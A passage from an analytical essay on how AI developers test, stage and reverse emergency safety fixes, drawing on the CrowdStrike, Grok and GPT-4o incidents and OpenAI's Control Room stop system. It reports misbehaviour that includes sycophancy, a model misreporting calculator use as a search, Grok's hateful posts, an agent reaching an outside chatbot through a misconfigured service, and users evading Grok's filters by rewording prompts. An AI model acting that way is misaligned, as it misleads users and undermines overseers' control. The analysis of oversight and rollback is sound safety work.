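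The five main updates in the study raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, each old version had solved between 121 and 296 problems, and its replacement failed 17 to 40 of those. An average score would not have shown these losses. The updates were complete new releases, so a narrow fix would probably break less.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip, using signs such as the new model's confidence. Confidence was most useful for multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions' probabilities more often helped with code. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version repaired some flips but also lost some of the new version's better answers. For an emergency fix, it is therefore better to rerun actual requests than to guess which answers will flip.

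Retrained classifiers have the same problem. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that takes inputs a text classifier handles correctly, alters them, and checks whether the next version handles the altered inputs as well as the last one did. Across three successive updates, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Only one came from storing the classifier's numbers less precisely, and the others came from retraining the classifier and from training a smaller one to imitate it.

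### A minimum test for an emergency fix

A developer with only a few hours could require four checks before an emergency fix reaches anyone.

| What to test | What to run | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| The reported flaw and its variants | The original prompts many times over, then rewordings, other languages, role-play and requests split into steps | The flaw still works in an easily found form |
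| Harmless requests | A fixed set, run on both the old and the new version, with many requests close to the flaw | More extra blocks than the limit set in advance |
| Important customer tasks | Short versions of the jobs that customers depend on most | A critical job fails |
| Interaction with other changes | The first three checks again, on the exact combination of weights, prompt and classifiers that will run | A fault that did not appear when the fix ran alone |

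People who did not build the fix should write some of the variants, because the builders know which examples they used and will tend to think of similar ones. In the hypothetical Portuguese case, a colleague would have found the gap by spending ten minutes translating the prompt.

The harmless requests should stay the same from one fix to the next, so that the developer notices when several small increases add up. But a random sample of traffic contains few requests related to any particular flaw. After a fix for wrong painkiller doses, the set should also include many questions about medicines from nurses and parents, because otherwise the test will mostly cover unrelated tasks such as writing emails.

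*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes something similar for customers' main jobs. A company keeps a small, frozen set of core tasks and past failures, and reruns it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. The grader checks that the new answers introduce no factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of private data, but allows the wording to differ. Past failures belong in the set because a new fix can undo an old one, as happened when Arif and colleagues trained safety patches in succession.

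The developer cannot know every customer's needs. Chishti and colleagues suggest that customers write down their own requirements and test each update against them. A company might require, for example, that generated code pass 95% of its tests and that every structured file have a valid format. In a trial with 25 prompts, login and database functions mostly stayed stable across versions of Claude, while structured output often changed. One version returned JavaScript when asked for Python. The trial was small, and the researchers set their pass marks by intuition. Even if every prompt had passed five times, the 125 passes would only have shown that the failure rate was below 2.4%.

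Customers can test an update only if they know about it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted model services over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes across 29 services, and the paper concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive. If a developer issues an emergency fix without notice, customers have to discover its side effects in their own products, so the developer should at least run the tests customers have submitted and tell them what it changed.

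Experienced testers could also spend an hour talking to the patched model, which would take little extra effort. The developer could tell them what the fix is for but give them no checklist, since OpenAI's experts sensed a fault that nobody had asked them to look for.

### Whether automated tests can make a second channel unnecessary

If all the normal tests ran in a few hours, hardly any fix would need to go out untested, and the urgent channel would rarely be used. This is a serious objection to the two-channel proposal, and improvements in automated testing have made it plausible. Microsoft already uses AI to choose the regression tests that a Windows change is most likely to affect, although it keeps broad validation and human code review.

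For models, the best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent conversations from users who allow this, strips out identifying details and replaces the old model's last answer with one from the new model. Automated graders then count the bad answers. With more computing power, the company can run more tests without writing new questions. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, against 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests, so there is less risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

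The forecasts were fairly good. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues behind the method, examined 13 cases in which a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. Its predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Auditing simulated conversations before GPT-5.1 came out would also have caught "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and presented the step as a search.

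For a narrow change to a classifier, the objection seems mostly right. The developer can replay several thousand harmless requests in an hour or two and measure the main side effect before the fix reaches any user. Releasing the fix to a small group first would add little and leave everyone else exposed to the flaw for longer.

The case is weaker for rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service handling a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times daily. The company says adversarial tests and red teaming remain necessary, and those take skilled people and time.

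Some forecasts were also far off. Williams and colleagues report that the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in the tools the model could use, so better engineering may reduce these errors.

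The main study left out conversations with attached files and all traffic from business customers and outside software. It also regenerated only one answer per conversation, so it could not show how a user would react to the new answer or what the model would do next. OpenAI has made progress in testing long tasks by having another model imitate the tools. When that model was given more information, such as the project's files, a checker could barely tell simulated sessions from real ones. But a hospital's records system or a bank's fraud software may respond to a fix in ways that replaying ChatGPT conversations would not reveal.

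A restricted channel could reveal such problems while few people depended on the fix. If 1% of a billion daily messages went through it, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about ten times on the first day. Someone would still have to recognise the failure. Users in OpenAI's A/B test used the sycophantic model, and their ratings counted in its favour.

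## Deciding who gets the fix first

Whether a restricted channel reduces the total harm depends mostly on who gets the hurried fix while everyone else waits for the tests.

### The same calculation for part of the traffic

The earlier inequality weighed the harm a developer allows by waiting against the expected loss from a defective fix. For a group, each side shrinks to the group's share. Let *a* be the group's share of the harm from the flaw, and *b* its share of ordinary use, which stands in for its share of the loss if the fix is defective. (These letters replace the *q* and *s* of the first section, where *b* had another meaning.) Giving the group the fix now is better than making it wait when

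*h* × *e* × *a* × *T* > (*q*<sub>0</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub>) × *L* × *d* × *b*.

The milder jailbreak from the earlier example does 2 units of harm a day, and the other numbers are unchanged (*e* = 0.8, *T* = 5, *q*<sub>0</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.13, *L* = 100 and *d* = 2).

| Who gets the fix now | *a* | *b* | Harm prevented | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 8 | 26 | Wait |
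| A random 2% of users | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.52 | Wait |
| The one customer with the bug, who makes up 2% of use | 1 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.52 | Ship |
| Volunteers making up 2% of use, none of them attackers | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.52 | Wait |

With these numbers, shipping to a group is worthwhile only if *a*/*b* is above 26/8, or 3.25. The group has to account for more than three times the share of harm expected from its size.

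In a random sample of any size, the ratio is 1, so sending a fix to a random 2% gives 2% of the net benefit of sending it to everyone. At 10 units of harm a day, a full release gains 40 − 26 = 14 units, and a release to 2% gains 0.28. If a fix is not worth sending to everyone, it is not worth sending to a random 2% either, at least for the protection it gives them.

### What a small release can reveal

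A random sample can still help find defects. In a staged rollout, the developer releases a change to a small share of users and expands the release if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose the developer gives the fix for the milder jailbreak to a random 2% of users for one day, and this trial reveals every defect the full tests would have caught. The trial causes an expected 0.13 × 100 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.26 units of harm. If no such defect exists, which has an 87% chance, everyone gets the fix four days before the tests would have finished. That prevents an expected 0.87 × 2 × 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 units of harm. A staged release is therefore better than waiting, even though an immediate release to everyone would have been a mistake.

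With these numbers, the trial has to catch about 80% of the extra defects to break even, because any defect it misses goes on to harm everyone for two days. A day is long enough to catch a fault that stops people from working, but users may never report one they like, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

The group most likely to reveal defects in a fix is rarely the one that most needs its protection. A random sample of users includes nurses, programmers and students in their usual proportions, so it shows how the fix affects all of them, but little of the harm occurs in that sample. A group chosen because the harm occurs there may use the model for one unusual purpose. The fix could work well for that group and still disrupt other users' work when the developer widens the release.

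### CrowdStrike's fast channel

The security company CrowdStrike had two update channels in July 2024, when a faulty file from the faster one crashed customers' Windows computers. Its product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each machine to detect attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes both channels.

The slow route carried Sensor Content, which includes program code and AI models. It arrives only with a new version of the sensor. CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on it, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers. Customers could keep some or all of their machines one or two versions behind.

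CrowdStrike designed the fast route to respond quickly to new threats, and it carried Rapid Response Content, data files describing suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, and CrowdStrike then released it without a staged rollout. CrowdStrike stressed that these files are configuration data and "not code". An AI developer might think of a system prompt or a classifier threshold the same way and test it as lightly.

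In February 2024, a new version of CrowdStrike's sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse the connections Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard, which accepts any value, for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. The first four sets of detection rules, released in March and April, didn't use that input either.

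On July 19 CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value in the 21st input. The Content Validator was also built for 21 inputs, so it let the rule through. Windows crashed when sensors tried to read the missing value. The file went out at 04:09 UTC, and the company withdrew it 78 minutes later. It took ten days for about 99% of Windows sensors to come back online.

Staying on an older sensor version out of caution did not protect customers if that version already had the new feature, because they had no similar control over the fast files. CrowdStrike described the update as part of regular operations, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. An AI company with a fast channel would have to keep routine changes out of it, or users would bear the risk of skipped tests without the benefit of an urgent repair.

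Microsoft's LDR branch was for lightly tested fixes that only a few customers needed. CrowdStrike's fast channel also carried lightly tested changes but sent them to many customers, so its failure supports restricting who gets such changes first. The crash came the next time Windows reported one of the relevant events to the sensor, so a trial on 1% of machines would very probably have exposed it within the 78 minutes. A delay of an hour or two would have done little harm.

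CrowdStrike has since adopted staged deployment for these files. A new file goes first to a small "canary" group and then to larger and larger groups of customers. After each step the company monitors the incoming data for a while and rolls the file back if it finds a problem. It also now tests every new set of rules individually, tries specific values in every field, and has the sensor check that an input exists before reading it.

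Customers can now choose where and when they receive the fast files. This is reasonable for security software, because a company that delays a detection rule mostly puts its own computers at risk. For many flaws in AI models, however, a customer who delays the fix puts other people at risk.

### Who the flaw hurts

A flaw that hurts only the customer who has it is the easiest to handle. If a model misreads the medication tables in one hospital's software, *a* is 1 and *b* is tiny. The hospital wants the fix and can check it against its own tables. It can also choose between a lightly tested repair and a week without the feature. Microsoft's old advice to install a hotfix only on systems with the specific problem would work well here.

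Other flaws hurt users in general, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did. The harm is roughly proportional to use, so *a* is close to *b*, and a restricted release is worthwhile mainly as a trial. Asking for volunteers may push *a* below *b*, because people who sign up for early versions tend to be curious about the software, and someone whom a flattering model is encouraging to quit a job on impulse probably won't think to volunteer.

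Opt-in release works worst for a flaw that lets a user hurt other people. Attackers won't volunteer for the fix, so giving it only to volunteers prevents almost none of the harm. The victims can't opt in to protect themselves, since they may never have used the model.

Assigning the fix at random isn't much better, because attackers can open more accounts. Suppose the fix covers a random 2% of accounts and each attacker has two accounts. The chance that both are covered is 0.02 × 0.02, so *a* falls from 2% to 0.04%. Even if the fix covers 90% of accounts, an attacker with three has a 27% chance that at least one still works. Once attackers share that information, they can also compare answers from covered and uncovered accounts to find out what the developer changed.

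### The Grok image limits of January 2026

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X, where users can publicly ask it to alter photos of other people. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, estimated 65% using a broader definition that also covered men and children.

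X's first limit, which began on January 8, allowed the Grok account to make images only for paying subscribers, and the number of images fell significantly. But the limit covered only that account. Any user could still press an "edit image" button on pictures posted to X, or use Grok's website for free, CNN (2026) reported. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app was also open to non-subscribers.

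Paying for an account also didn't show that a user had good intentions. Ashley St. Clair, whose photos users had turned into explicit images, told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. Her verified subscription had cost $8 a month, so an abuser could avoid the limit for roughly that price.

On January 14, X added limits by subject and by country. It said it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). In countries where such images are illegal, it also blocked Grok on X from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear.

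Journalists soon found ways around both. TechSpot (2026) reported that The Verge could still use free accounts in Britain, one of the blocked countries, to get Grok to undress images of real women, often just by changing the wording. A male reporter at The Verge also had Grok undress photos of himself, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. He used the app, X's chatbot interface and the website, which didn't require an account. Conger and colleagues noted that Grok's public account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

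The most systematic check by journalists was Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the US and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and each other, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They often said that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

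| Dates of the test | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 cases in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. With samples this small, a difference of that size would turn up in about one comparison in ten even if nothing had changed. The prompts were also designed to provoke abuse, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users succeeded.

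The best evidence for that is *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study of public conversations between February 19 and March 27, after all of these limits had taken effect. An AI model flagged suspicious cases among 50,041 conversations in which Grok had produced an image, and a person checked each flagged case. In 1,526 of the conversations, or about 3%, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of what appeared to be a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

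The 41% and 65% from January counted images that were sexualised in any way, whether or not the user had asked for that, so this 3% is not directly comparable with them. Fontana and colleagues had no data from before the limits and drew no conclusion about whether the limits had worked. They also couldn't see private use, so their figures would miss abuse that had moved from public replies to the app. Only 5.2% of successful requests asked for swimwear, while 54.1% asked for some other or broader sexualised outfit, such as a bunny or maid costume. This may be because the block on bikinis worked and users asked for something else.

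X's limits still did some good. Reuters found that the public account was no longer producing images in the same large numbers, and a picture posted in public replies, where the victim's friends and colleagues may see it, probably does more damage than one that stays on the abuser's phone. But the announcement reassured people too early. Britain's media regulator welcomed it, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, although Reuters was still obtaining such images at the end of the month.

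Nothing suggests that xAI limited the fixes to part of its traffic to test them first. A block across all of Grok's products was probably feasible, given the refusals by its three competitors. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that the company removed Grok's guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. It also points out that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU mentioned Grok. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026. A more careful developer would have closed the obvious gaps sooner, but its users could just as easily have moved from a fixed product to an unfixed one.

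### Groups worth singling out

A restricted channel best suits groups that attackers cannot easily leave or that contain no attackers. A product's users are sometimes such a group. In an invented example, a coding tool deletes files whenever a folder's name contains an ampersand. People who use the same model in a chat app have no files for it to delete, so the developer can prevent all the harm by sending the fix only to the coding tool. Limiting a fix to one product didn't work with Grok because several products could make the same picture.

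Restricting a fix by task is better suited to misuse, because the fix applies whichever account sends the request. Fable 5's classifiers work this way, and according to Anthropic they are triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If nearly all dangerous requests occur in those sessions, *a*/*b* is close to 20. Anthropic used a very broad biology block at launch so that everyone else could use the model while staff refined the block.

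A developer could apply the same idea to an emergency fix by running an untested classifier only on requests that a tested one rates as slightly suspicious. Nurses asking about painkillers might notice some extra blocks, but people writing emails would not. However, the tested classifier could rate a clever jailbreak as harmless, and the new one would then never check it.

The fix can instead go first to accounts with risk signals, such as a record of abusive requests. Abuse of Grok was concentrated enough for this to matter. Fontana and colleagues found that 839 of the 19,998 people who asked for images, or 4.2%, made all of the confirmed abusive requests. The 170 people who made more than one accounted for 857 of those requests, or 56.2%, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3%.

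The method would work less well in practice than these figures suggest, because a developer can't identify a repeat abuser until after the first offence. If X had imposed a stricter safeguard on every account immediately after its first confirmed case, it could have prevented at most 857 − 170 = 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. That is still about ten times the group's share of the people asking for images, compared with a ratio of 3.25 in the invented example. This assumes that nobody opens a new account. On the other hand, the study sampled only part of the traffic, so it probably missed some repeat offences. Fontana and colleagues concluded that targeted restrictions could "mitigate (but not eliminate)" the problem.

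An automatic signal would also flag innocent people. The AI model in the study flagged 2,643 conversations, and the human reviewer rejected 1,117 (42%) of those flags. A ban based on such a signal would be unfair to many users. Giving those users a lightly tested safety filter is easier to justify, since an innocent person would only have a few pictures refused. Detecting patterns across many requests also requires keeping records of them, and Anthropic required users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it retain all traffic for 30 days.

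Business customers who agree to receive fixes early have some practical advantages as first recipients. The developer knows who they are, can warn them in advance and can ask them to report problems to a named engineer. The customers can also run the fix on their own tasks before their staff depend on it.

Letting customers accept a fix early helps against attackers only when the attack needs something that those customers have. Suppose a jailbreak makes a bank's customer-service assistant reveal other people's balances. The attacker can't get those balances from any other company's assistant, so the bank can protect its customers by accepting the fix early, even if nobody else does. But if the jailbreak yields instructions for making a nerve agent, the attacker can get them through a company that declined the fix.

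### One model with two sets of safeguards

The split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricts access to a dangerous capability rather than to a fix, so it is not an existing version of the two-channel proposal. When Anthropic trained its new classifier in June 2026, it applied the classifier to Fable 5 for all users at the same time.

Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in stages, starting with its own products, and said it would restore the versions offered through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. The company didn't describe this order as a way of testing the classifier.

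Anthropic can also vary the safeguards by subject. For approved biology researchers, it planned a version that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones.

In an emergency, a developer could use such controls to exempt trusted people from a crude fix. Suppose a jailbreak does 5 units of harm a day, and the other numbers stay as before. Sending the fix to everyone would prevent 20 units of harm at an expected loss of 26, so the developer should wait. But suppose vetted security professionals cause 1% of the harm and would suffer 30% of the loss, because the fix tends to block the work they do. If the developer exempts them, the fix prevents 20 × 0.99 = 19.8 units of harm at an expected loss of 26 × 0.7 = 18.2, so it is worth shipping at once.

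The exempt group would be similar to the emergency services and energy firms on O'Brien and colleagues' list, and it would have the same weakness, because an attacker who steals a trusted account also gets the exemption. The developer would have to vet these customers before an emergency, because checking that a customer actually defends a power grid takes time.

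## Undoing a fix: what the developer can reverse and what the user can

Even if a developer chooses carefully who gets an emergency fix, it will break some recipients' work, and they will want the old behaviour back. Windows users can remove an update after installing it, as customers once did with LDR hotfixes, or stay on the old version by not installing the update, but neither option always works. Microsoft's *How to uninstall a Windows Update* notes that users cannot remove some updates, and advises them to understand the risks before removing a security update.

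Most people who use a hosted model cannot undo a fix. Business customers can usually stay on an old version of the weights for a limited time, but the developer still decides which safeguards to run with it.

### How Microsoft switches off a single change

Microsoft built Known Issue Rollback so that customers no longer have to remove a whole cumulative update because of one faulty change. When its developers fix a bug that isn't a security flaw, they keep the old code and add the new code beside it. Each time the program reaches that code, Windows checks a setting on the device to decide which version to run. If the fix proves faulty, Microsoft changes the setting and leaves the rest of the update in place.

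Home computers receive the changed setting automatically through Windows Update within 24 hours, though they may need to restart, according to Microsoft's *Known Issue Rollback* (Vernon, 2021). In organisations, administrators apply the setting using a template from Microsoft. Vernon estimated that about 80% of the fixes for recent versions of Windows 10 could be turned off this way.

Vernon, who works at Microsoft, describes how an optional update in April 2020 stopped some games from running because add-ons bought from the Microsoft Store no longer appeared licensed. On April 27 Microsoft's social media team noticed about a dozen posts describing the problem. By April 29 engineers had found the faulty change, and that evening the company decided to roll it back. Within a day it had changed the setting on 145 million devices, and by May 3 on 236 million.

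Only about 170,000 devices had installed the update by April 29, fewer than one in a thousand of those that eventually got the new setting. On most devices, the rollback therefore disabled the fault before the update arrived. If Microsoft had sent the update to everyone on the first day, the rollback would have come too late for many more players.

Microsoft does not use this method for security fixes, because it leaves the old code on the device, and old code is typically easier to exploit. Undoing a security fix reopens the flaw to attackers, which is more serious than the nuisance an ordinary bug may cause if it returns.

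An AI developer could put a new line in the system prompt or a new classifier behind a similar switch. Microsoft's objection is weaker here, since the old classifier would be on the developer's servers, where attackers can't reach it unless the developer turns it back on. A fix to the model's weights is harder to switch off because nobody can identify which weights contain it, so the developer has to keep a complete second copy of the model.

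### What a pinned version keeps fixed

Version pinning lets a customer keep using one dated version of a model. Developers offer it through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. A customer that asks OpenAI for "gpt-5-2025-08-07" gets that version every time, whereas OpenAI can change which version a general name such as "gpt-4" refers to. The forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes OpenAI's explanation from 2023 that it lets customers pin because a new release improves most measures but may do worse on some tasks.

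A contributor to the thread supposed that OpenAI waits before moving its pointers so that early adopters can find faults first, which would make early adopters a trial group for everyone else. The "chat-latest" pointer is meant to move, and OpenAI moved it on November 24, 2026. For software in regular use, OpenAI's *Changelog* recommends the GPT-6.2 models rather than "chat-latest".

Users can stay on a pinned version only until the developer retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. On October 14, 2026, however, it announced the end of two dated versions of GPT-4o only three months ahead, and its retirement page doesn't explain the shorter notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models in *Model deprecations*.

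Cloud companies that resell the models can set their own dates. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reported that Microsoft's Azure scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments to start on March 9, 2026, three weeks before their retirement. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* instead told customers that requests naming Claude Opus 4 would fail after May 1. Automatic upgrades avoid the outage that failed requests cause, but the customer may end up running a model it has never tested without noticing.

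Chat app users can choose only among the models the app offers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, although business and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of the chatbot until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. API customers still had it in early December.

Pinning almost certainly freezes only the weights. In its retirement policy, OpenAI promises access to a model but doesn't commit to keeping its classifiers unchanged. Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 also suggest that safeguards can change under a fixed model name. The day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make one hidden set of safeguards visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It later added the new cybersecurity classifier and retrained the biology one, still under the name Fable 5. This evidence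 is indirect, but it fits the system's design, in which the classifiers run outside the model. API customers normally write their own system prompts, so changes to the chat app's prompt don't affect them.

An emergency classifier can therefore suddenly block a customer's requests even if the customer has pinned a version to avoid surprises. This is useful for safety because the developer can protect old versions without retiring them.

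Fixes to the weights have the opposite problem. Suppose a developer retrains its model to resist a jailbreak and releases the result under a new date. Customers who pinned the old version keep using it, and an attacker can too by requesting it by name. If the developer gives six months' notice before retiring the old version, the flaw could stay available for that long after the fix is announced. The developer also has to put a classifier in front of the old version or withdraw it early. OpenAI allows for early withdrawal by making its notice periods subject to safety and compliance concerns, so customers can't rely on a pinned version in an emergency that calls for a hurried fix.

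### Whether users should be able to refuse a fix

Customers often know better than the developer what a fix has broken. If the hospital in the earlier painkiller example could undo the ban on mentioning doses, it could restore the old instructions within minutes and have a pharmacist check each answer. Otherwise, it has to wait for the developer to read its complaint and act on it.

Access to the old version also lets customers compare it with the new one. OpenAI advises them to run representative requests on both models before they switch, which is possible only while both are running. If many hospitals went back to the old version on the same day, that would also strongly suggest to the developer that something was wrong. But mostly customers with a complaint would go back, so their numbers would not show how common the fault was.

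A fix against misuse could be worse than no fix if users can switch it off. Suppose a jailbreak does 10 units of harm a day, and a fix prevents 8 of them but does 3 units of harm by blocking harmless requests. Without a switch, the fix has a net benefit of 5 units a day. Now suppose the developer gives everyone a switch. All the attackers use it, because the fix is in their way, but only a tenth of ordinary users look for it. The fix then prevents none of the jailbreak's harm and still does 2.7 units of harm a day to ordinary users.

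Even users who are harmed by a flaw may want it back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a passionate campaign to preserve GPT-4o. One critic took the campaign as evidence against the model. He thought GPT-4o was especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that people resisted its retirement because it had become so good at pleasing them. He may be right about some of them, but the argument would be wrong if applied to everyone who prefers an old model, since a company might like GPT-4o only because its software already works with it.

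Whether to let customers undo a fix, like whether to let them opt in to one, depends largely on whom the flaw hurts. A developer could offer rollback when a flaw endangers only the customer's own users and refuse it when others are at risk, but a single fix may address both dangers. For example, a filter against dangerous drug advice might protect patients from wrong doses and also stop a poisoner.

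### What customers can have instead

A developer that doesn't let users undo a fix can still tell them about it on the day of release. The notice can omit the details of the flaw. "We have tightened the cybersecurity filter, and some debugging requests may fail" would be enough for most programmers and would reveal little to attackers.

Telling users why each request was blocked is more controversial. According to Goldman, Fable 5 at launch notified users when a cybersecurity or biology request went to the weaker model, but gave weakened answers about building frontier language models without notice. Anthropic expected this hidden restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that users could not tell whether an answer had been weakened, and that uncertainty can make people doubt even the answers the restriction did not affect.

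One argument for some secrecy is that an attacker who sees which filter stopped a request can reword it and try again. Secretly weakening the answer may waste more of the attacker's time, but it would also mislead a doctor or engineer who acts on it. When Anthropic agreed to make the safeguards visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Giving users a broad reason, such as "blocked by a temporary biology filter", seems a reasonable compromise for most emergency fixes.

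Fallback to a weaker model works better when the user is told about it, because they then know to check the answer or go elsewhere. A customer who needs the stronger model should also be able to appeal by sending the blocked request to a person who can correct the filter or make an exception. Appeals help with repeated mistakes, such as a filter that rejects one laboratory's work every day, but are too slow for a nurse who needs an answer immediately.

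Letting vetted customers roll back a fix is the closest safe equivalent to the Windows user's power. Developers already give vetted customers different access. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for security defenders the company had approved. A developer could let such customers switch off an emergency filter that interferes with their work, but only for a fixed period and for approved tasks. The filter would stay on for vetted customers who had no trouble with it, so attackers would have fewer unprotected accounts to steal than if every vetted customer were exempted in advance.

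### Reversing a fix from the centre

A developer can reverse a change to a hosted model without asking customers to install anything. On July 9, 2025, OpenAI deployed a faulty code change that made many requests to one of its models fail for about 20 minutes and disrupted search in ChatGPT for about 35. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) reports that the company quickly rolled the change back, and the incident lasted 55 minutes. In the Microsoft Store case, Microsoft needed about three days to reach 236 million computers, and each had to restart. Replacing the weights behind a popular service takes longer than undoing a code change. OpenAI took 24 hours to return to the older GPT-4o.

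The developer's own monitoring shows failed requests quickly but may take longer to show bad answers, as xAI found in the same week. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, an update to the code behind Grok's account on X brought back a set of old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes how the bot began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler".

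The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Its staff had noticed bad replies that morning, so the bot apparently kept posting for at least three hours while they investigated. They removed instructions in a series of experiments until they found the lines responsible. These included an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and another to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok joined in when a thread was full of hate speech. xAI then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

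The company could have disabled the bot before looking for the cause. A day without its public replies would have harmed few people. The decision would be harder for a model that a hospital or an electricity company depends on.

The Grok case also shows a danger in keeping old versions available. To be able to roll back, a developer has to store earlier prompts, classifiers and weights, and someone can redeploy any of them by mistake. The developer should at least record why it withdrew each one and add a technical block that prevents it from running without approval.

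A quick reversal is also not always the right response to a defective safety fix, because it reopens the original flaw. In the terms used earlier, the fix is worth keeping for the moment if

*h* × *e* > *L*,

that is, if the harm it still prevents each day is greater than the daily loss from the defect. With the earlier values of *L* = 100 and *e* = 0.8, the break-even point is a flaw that does 125 units of harm a day. Below that, the developer should withdraw the fix at once. Above it, the developer should leave the fix running while it prepares a better one, or suspend the affected feature if that would cost less.

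### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a much faster way to stop a model, though only for research. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on OpenAI's research computers, including training runs and evaluations. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. OpenAI's November 2026 account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists the system among the company's safeguards.

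A monitoring model checks the model's reasoning and actions in each job. If it finds a serious problem, the job's identification number goes to Control Room. The next time that job asks the model for output, the servers check its permission and refuse. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to a temporary store of earlier permissions, which OpenAI is working to speed up. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request it covers.

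The 35 seconds begin only once someone, or the monitoring system, decides to stop the job. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a case from September 20, when a research agent used a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The company stopped the job two and a half hours after that. A faster switch would have saved little time if staff spent most of the delay working out what had happened.

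Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models. Models that serve customers run on a separate, more centralised system with its own procedures for taking a model down, according to 凤凰网. The 35-second figure therefore doesn't show how fast OpenAI could remove a faulty fix from ChatGPT. Also, Control Room only stops output, whereas a rollback has to replace the faulty version with a working older one.

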